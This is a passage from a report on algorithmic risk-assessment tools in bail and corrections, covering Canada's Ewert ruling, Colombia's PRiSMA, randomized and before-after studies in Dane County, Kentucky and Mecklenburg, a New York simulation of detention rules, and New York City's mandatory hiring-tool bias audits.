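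Most of the judges agreed that the service had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners as accurate as possible. They faulted the service for failing to investigate whether the tools were biased, but did not find that the tools were biased. They said the service might have to change the tools or stop using them, depending on what the research showed.

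Ewert's constitutional claims failed. His discrimination claim failed because he had not proved that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. The lack of research that helped his statutory claim therefore weakened his constitutional case. A published study comparing outcomes at each score could have supported or undermined both.

The Canadian ruling requires more of the authorities than *Loomis* does. Wisconsin lets judges use an unvalidated tool if they receive a warning about it, whereas the Canadian court expected the prison service to find out whether its tools worked. But the ruling sets no fairness criterion or tolerance, so the prison service could limit its study to how accurately scores rank Indigenous prisoners. The statute applies only to the federal prison service, so the decision does not directly govern bail.

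The Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, used American pretrial tools as a warning for Canada in *The Rise and Fall of AI and Algorithms in American Criminal Justice* (2020). Such systems were not yet in wide use in Canada, and the commission wanted rules in place before courts adopted them. Its concerns included the choice between competing measures of fairness and the limits of lawsuits as a form of regulation. *Ewert* supports the concern about lawsuits, since the ruling came 18 years after the prison service learned of the problem.

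In 2024, the Commission and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published a voluntary guide for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights. It can help an agency look for discrimination, but the agency would still have to choose a fairness criterion for a bail tool.

### Colombia's tool for prosecutors

PRiSMA is the only one of these foreign tools made for pretrial detention. Colombia's Attorney General's Office developed it to estimate the risk that a suspect will reoffend and help prosecutors decide when to ask a judge for detention. Supporters presented it as a way to focus detention on the people most likely to commit new crimes. That is a claim about accuracy, and it is hard to find a public commitment to equal results across groups or an independent audit of the tool. It is also unclear how widely prosecutors use it now.

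Because PRiSMA advises prosecutors, an audit of court decisions alone could miss much of its effect. Suppose 100 suspects in each of two groups would not reoffend, and the tool leads prosecutors to seek detention for 40 in the first group and 20 in the second. If judges grant half the requests in each group, they will appear to treat the groups equally, but they will jail 20 people from the first group and 10 from the second. An auditor would need the scores of everyone prosecutors assessed, including people they never asked to detain.

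## Do stated criteria and published audits change court decisions?

No published study seems to have compared courts that audit their tools against a stated fairness criterion with similar courts that don't. Researchers have studied what happens when judges receive risk scores. Judges often depart from the scores, and the release matrix and local bail rules can affect decisions more than the scoring formula does. A fairer score may therefore leave decisions as unequal as before. The closest evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City, where few employers have published the required audits of their hiring tools.

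### How often do judges follow a score?

In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 61.5% of cases, were more lenient in 24%, and were stricter in 14%.

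In a randomized trial in four Utah counties, seeing the PSA and the recommendation from the local matrix made judges more lenient, but they still rejected most recommendations for release without cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases in which judges set bail from paper files, without a hearing. A random subset of the files included the PSA and the recommendation. The recommendation was release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. In those cases, judges required cash bail 80% of the time when they could not see the recommendation and 72% of the time when they could.

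Judges may also rely on a tool less over time. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges changed their practices when they first received risk assessments but later used them less. Judges' reasons for this can have little to do with accuracy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about their own legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores. A score that misrepresents someone's risk can discredit the judge who relied on it.

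Three other places have evidence on release, later arrests and racial gaps:

| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Kentucky | Mecklenburg County, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | Hearings with and without the PSA, chosen at random | Before and after a 2011 law | Results after June 2014 against the earlier trend |
| **Bail decisions** | Modest shift toward the recommendations | Release without bail up 13 points at first | Money bail in 40% of cases; 51% predicted |
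| **New arrests or charges** | 28% with the PSA, 27% without | Increased | 28%; 25% predicted |
| **Missed court** | No significant change | Increased | 19%; 18.5% predicted |
| **Racial gaps** | No significant change | No change in detention after accounting for regional trends | Little change among people at the same risk level |

### The Dane County trial

Dane County offers the strongest evidence of the three because its study was randomized. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab gave the PSA scores and matrix recommendation to the court commissioner and both lawyers in a random half of first hearings. Commissioners chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment.

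The final results appear in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners moved toward the recommendations, as their decisions for people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6 illustrate:

| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
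| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes did not lead to significant differences in new arrests, violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers concluded that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong. An interim analysis had about 950 cases in each group. If the final groups were that size, the 95% confidence interval for the one-point difference in new arrests would run from about −3 to +5 points. A small change in a racial gap would be even harder to detect, because each racial group contains only some of the cases.

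In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the interim data to test whether the PSA made bail decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as a mistake if it required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not. Nobody can observe what people assigned cash bail would have done without it, but because the two halves were similar at the start, the researchers could calculate the difference between the halves' error rates without knowing either rate exactly.

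Agreement with the recommendations rose from 70% to 75.5% of cases, but the error rate did not improve. Commissioners required cash bail in about 25% of cases in both halves. Following the recommendations alone would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent arrests than the commissioners made with or without the PSA, and in particular would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Ordering commissioners to follow the tool would therefore have made their decisions more consistent with the matrix but probably less accurate.

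An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the PSA had little effect on racial differences in judges' decisions but widened the gap between men and women. The PSA does not use sex, so a score can change how judges treat a protected group even when it leaves out the protected trait.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect on outcomes. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with different scores for risk of missing court missed it at similar rates. The other is that bail rarely changed behavior; they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

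*Triage Score* explains why the second possibility matters. A risk score estimates what someone will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Some people would be arrested with or without bail, others would not be arrested in either case, and bail might even lead to an arrest that would not otherwise have happened. If the 5% estimate is right, wrongly flagged defendants in Dane County could lose money or liberty, while flagging people correctly would make the public almost no safer. Equalizing error rates between racial groups would spread that burden more evenly without improving public safety.

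### Kentucky changed the recommendation

Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. A 2011 law made the assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and favored release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

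The effect on releases was smaller. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were free before trial rose from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool. Many of the people who no longer needed bail would probably have paid it anyway. Stevenson also found increases in missed court dates and new arrests, so the additional releases had some drawbacks.

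The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the risk score from the effect of the recommendation attached to it. Between 2011 and 2013, the scores judges received stayed the same while the recommendations changed, and bail decisions changed with them. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a release turns out badly. An auditor who examined only the scores would have found no change, even though defendants with the same scores were receiving different decisions.

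The law's effects by race depended partly on geography. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than defendants in cities and suburbs. That gap shrank and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more to the law. Kentucky's rural areas are also whiter than its cities. Suppose a rural area has 900 white and 100 black defendants, and a city has 600 white and 400 black defendants. If the release rate rises by 10 points for both groups in the rural area and by 2 points for both in the city, it will rise by 6.8 points for white defendants overall but only 3.6 points for black defendants.

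Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for these regional trends. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges making initial bail decisions were more likely to override a recommendation of release for black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants at the same risk level. The two findings are compatible, since a decision to require bail does not always lead to detention. A test of whether the tool was calibrated by race would not detect racial gaps in detention or in overrides.

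### Most of Mecklenburg's change came before the score

Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, replaced Virginia's tool with the PSA in June 2014. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, studied 93,950 cases for the research organization MDRC. They used cases from January 2012 to May 2014 to predict what would have happened without the reform, then compared the predictions with actual results, focusing on people arrested in December 2014, six months after the change.

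The county trained its staff and encouraged a presumption of release, and these steps, rather than the tool, probably explain much of the fall in money bail. A magistrate set the first conditions soon after arrest, before anyone had calculated a PSA score. At that stage, release without bail was already 12 points above the prediction, and detention was 16 points below it.

To look for an effect of the score itself, the researchers examined domestic violence cases, which had to go to a judge who could see the PSA. Judges required money bail in 51% of these cases, compared with a predicted 54%. This is weak evidence of any effect, and judges may behave differently in other cases. The judges were also already receiving scores from the older tool, so the study does not show what would happen in a court that had never used such a tool.

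The rate of new charges while cases were pending was 2.4 points higher than predicted. The excess was 5.2 points among higher-risk defendants and 0.6 among low-risk defendants. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, a summary from the study's funder, reports "no increase" in new crime. The study's own wording, no detectable effect, is safer. The researchers did not test the estimates for statistical significance, and the mix of cases was changing at the time.

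The supplementary report by Redcross and colleagues shows that bail decisions can be nearly equal across races even when risk scores are not. The PSA and matrix rated 18.6% of black defendants and 9.1% of white defendants as high risk. But within each risk level, judges required money bail from black and white defendants at almost identical rates. They also required it at similar rates for moderate-risk (49%) and high-risk (48%) defendants. Combining the bail rates with the share of each race at each risk level gives overall rates of about 44% for black defendants and 42% for white defendants.

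If judges had instead required bail from all high-risk defendants and nobody else, the rates would have been 18.6% for black defendants and 9.1% for white defendants. Far fewer people of each race would have needed money to leave jail, but black defendants would have been about twice as likely as white defendants to need it. This calculation leaves out the matrix's stricter rules for serious charges, which would raise both figures. Judges who ignore a score can therefore narrow a racial gap while requiring bail from more people.

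### Changing who gets scored

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Picard, Watkins and colleagues, 2019), the simulation that California's Judicial Council cited, suggests that the rules around a tool can affect racial disparities more than the choice of fairness criterion. Researchers at the Center for Court Innovation built a research tool that used criminal history, the current charge, age and sex to predict a new arrest within two years. They applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015, and no judge saw the scores.

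At the highest of the tool's five levels, between 70% and 72% of each racial group had a new arrest. The tool was less well calibrated at the moderate level, where the figures were 39% for black defendants, 33% for Hispanic defendants and 26% for white defendants. The researchers then calculated how many people a court would detain under different rules:

| Rule | Black defendants detained | Hispanic defendants detained | White defendants detained |
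|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions in 2015 | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Detain the top two risk levels | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Detain the top risk level only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Detain everyone charged with a violent felony or domestic violence | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Detain people with one of those charges only if they are also in the top two risk levels | 13% | 14% | 13% |

The tool's points and calibration are the same in every row that uses it. If a developer had promised calibration at each level, a test of that promise would give the same result whichever rule the court chose. But the gap between black and white defendants ranges from 19 percentage points to zero. The combined rule in the bottom row would also cut detention by about half compared with judges' actual decisions.

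The published figures for the combined rule are hard to reconcile, though. The rule would wrongly detain 14% of white defendants who had no new arrest, while a rule that detained everyone in the top two levels would wrongly detain only 10%. That cannot be right, because everyone detained under the combined rule is also in those levels. The detention rates also look odd. If they are correct, more than 80% of white defendants with violent or domestic violence charges were in the top two levels, compared with 18% of white defendants overall, although those charges add no points to the score.

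The claim that the combined rule removes the disparity therefore needs checking, but the case for looking at policy does not depend on it. Detaining people by charge alone produces a 6-point gap between black and white defendants, smaller than the gap from the score at either cut-off. But the charge predicts future arrests poorly. Among people who had no new arrest, the charge rule would have detained 21% of black defendants and 15% of white defendants, about the same as judges did.

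The simulation also assumes that judges follow the rule, which is doubtful given the evidence from Utah and Kentucky. Police and prosecutors might also respond to the rule by choosing more serious charges when they want someone held. A county could test the combined rule on its own records before adopting it, and afterward publish detention rates by race and charge to show whether the results match the simulation.

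### What followed unfavorable findings?

Virginia revised the VPRAI because of a validation study, the clearest case of a study leading to a change. It is harder to find a court that has publicly dropped a tool because it failed a fairness test. Several institutions changed course after criticism, but the timing alone does not show that an audit was the reason.

Dane County kept using the PSA. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the county would provide PSA scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The final results came four years later, so the expansion was not a response to them. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported the results, including the failure to achieve the "hoped-for improvements", but announced no decision to revise or drop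 the tool.

One possible explanation is that the council had been on hiatus for more than a year because it lacked staff, and its committees on racial disparities and pretrial reform could not meet. By May 2025, a leaflet about its pretrial committee stated that the PSA "did not have an effect" in the county. In February 2026, Dane County (2026) announced that it had won a place in a national program offering 12 months of help with reviewing its pretrial system and data. The help comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which also supports the PSA's users. The review could lead the county to reconsider the tool, but the announcement does not show that the trial prompted the review.

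New York City redesigned its release assessment using more than 1.6 million cases. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* describes reducing racial disparities as a fundamental aim, alongside keeping court appearance rates high and reducing detention. Public criticism of risk tools may have influenced the redesign. Lum and Shah audited a different tool, the one for supervised release, and a shared concern about race is not evidence that their audit caused the redesign.

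The Pretrial Justice Institute, a national reform group that had promoted risk tools for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. It gave its reason publicly, which makes this reversal easier to explain than the others. The institute argued that the tools rely on data shaped by structural racism and deepen the resulting inequality, whatever their brand or scientific quality. No audit of calibration or error rates could answer this objection or Green's. The institute had no power to remove a tool from a court, and new counties have continued to adopt the PSA.

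### New York City's hiring audits

Employers have more experience than courts with mandatory published bias audits. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent audit every year and post a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, or how highly it scores them. The law sets no limit on disparities, so an employer can comply even if its audit shows a large one.

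For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and legally required notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with poor results also has an incentive to decide that its tool is not covered.

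Enforcement did little to resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools in about two years. Few applicants are likely to complain about software they do not know an employer has used.

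Courts should be easier to monitor than private employers because they are public bodies, the tools they use are usually known, and a state agency can do the audits itself, as California's did for its pilot counties. A missing audit would also be easier to notice. But a county may need approval from a state court or legislature to replace a tool after a bad result, while an employer can replace one without asking anyone.

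The comparison is also limited because hiring tools often screen out applicants before a person considers them, whereas a judge can reject a risk score in each case. The counts of posted audits measure compliance with a publication rule, not whether any employer changed its hiring after an audit, which would be the equivalent of a change in bail decisions.
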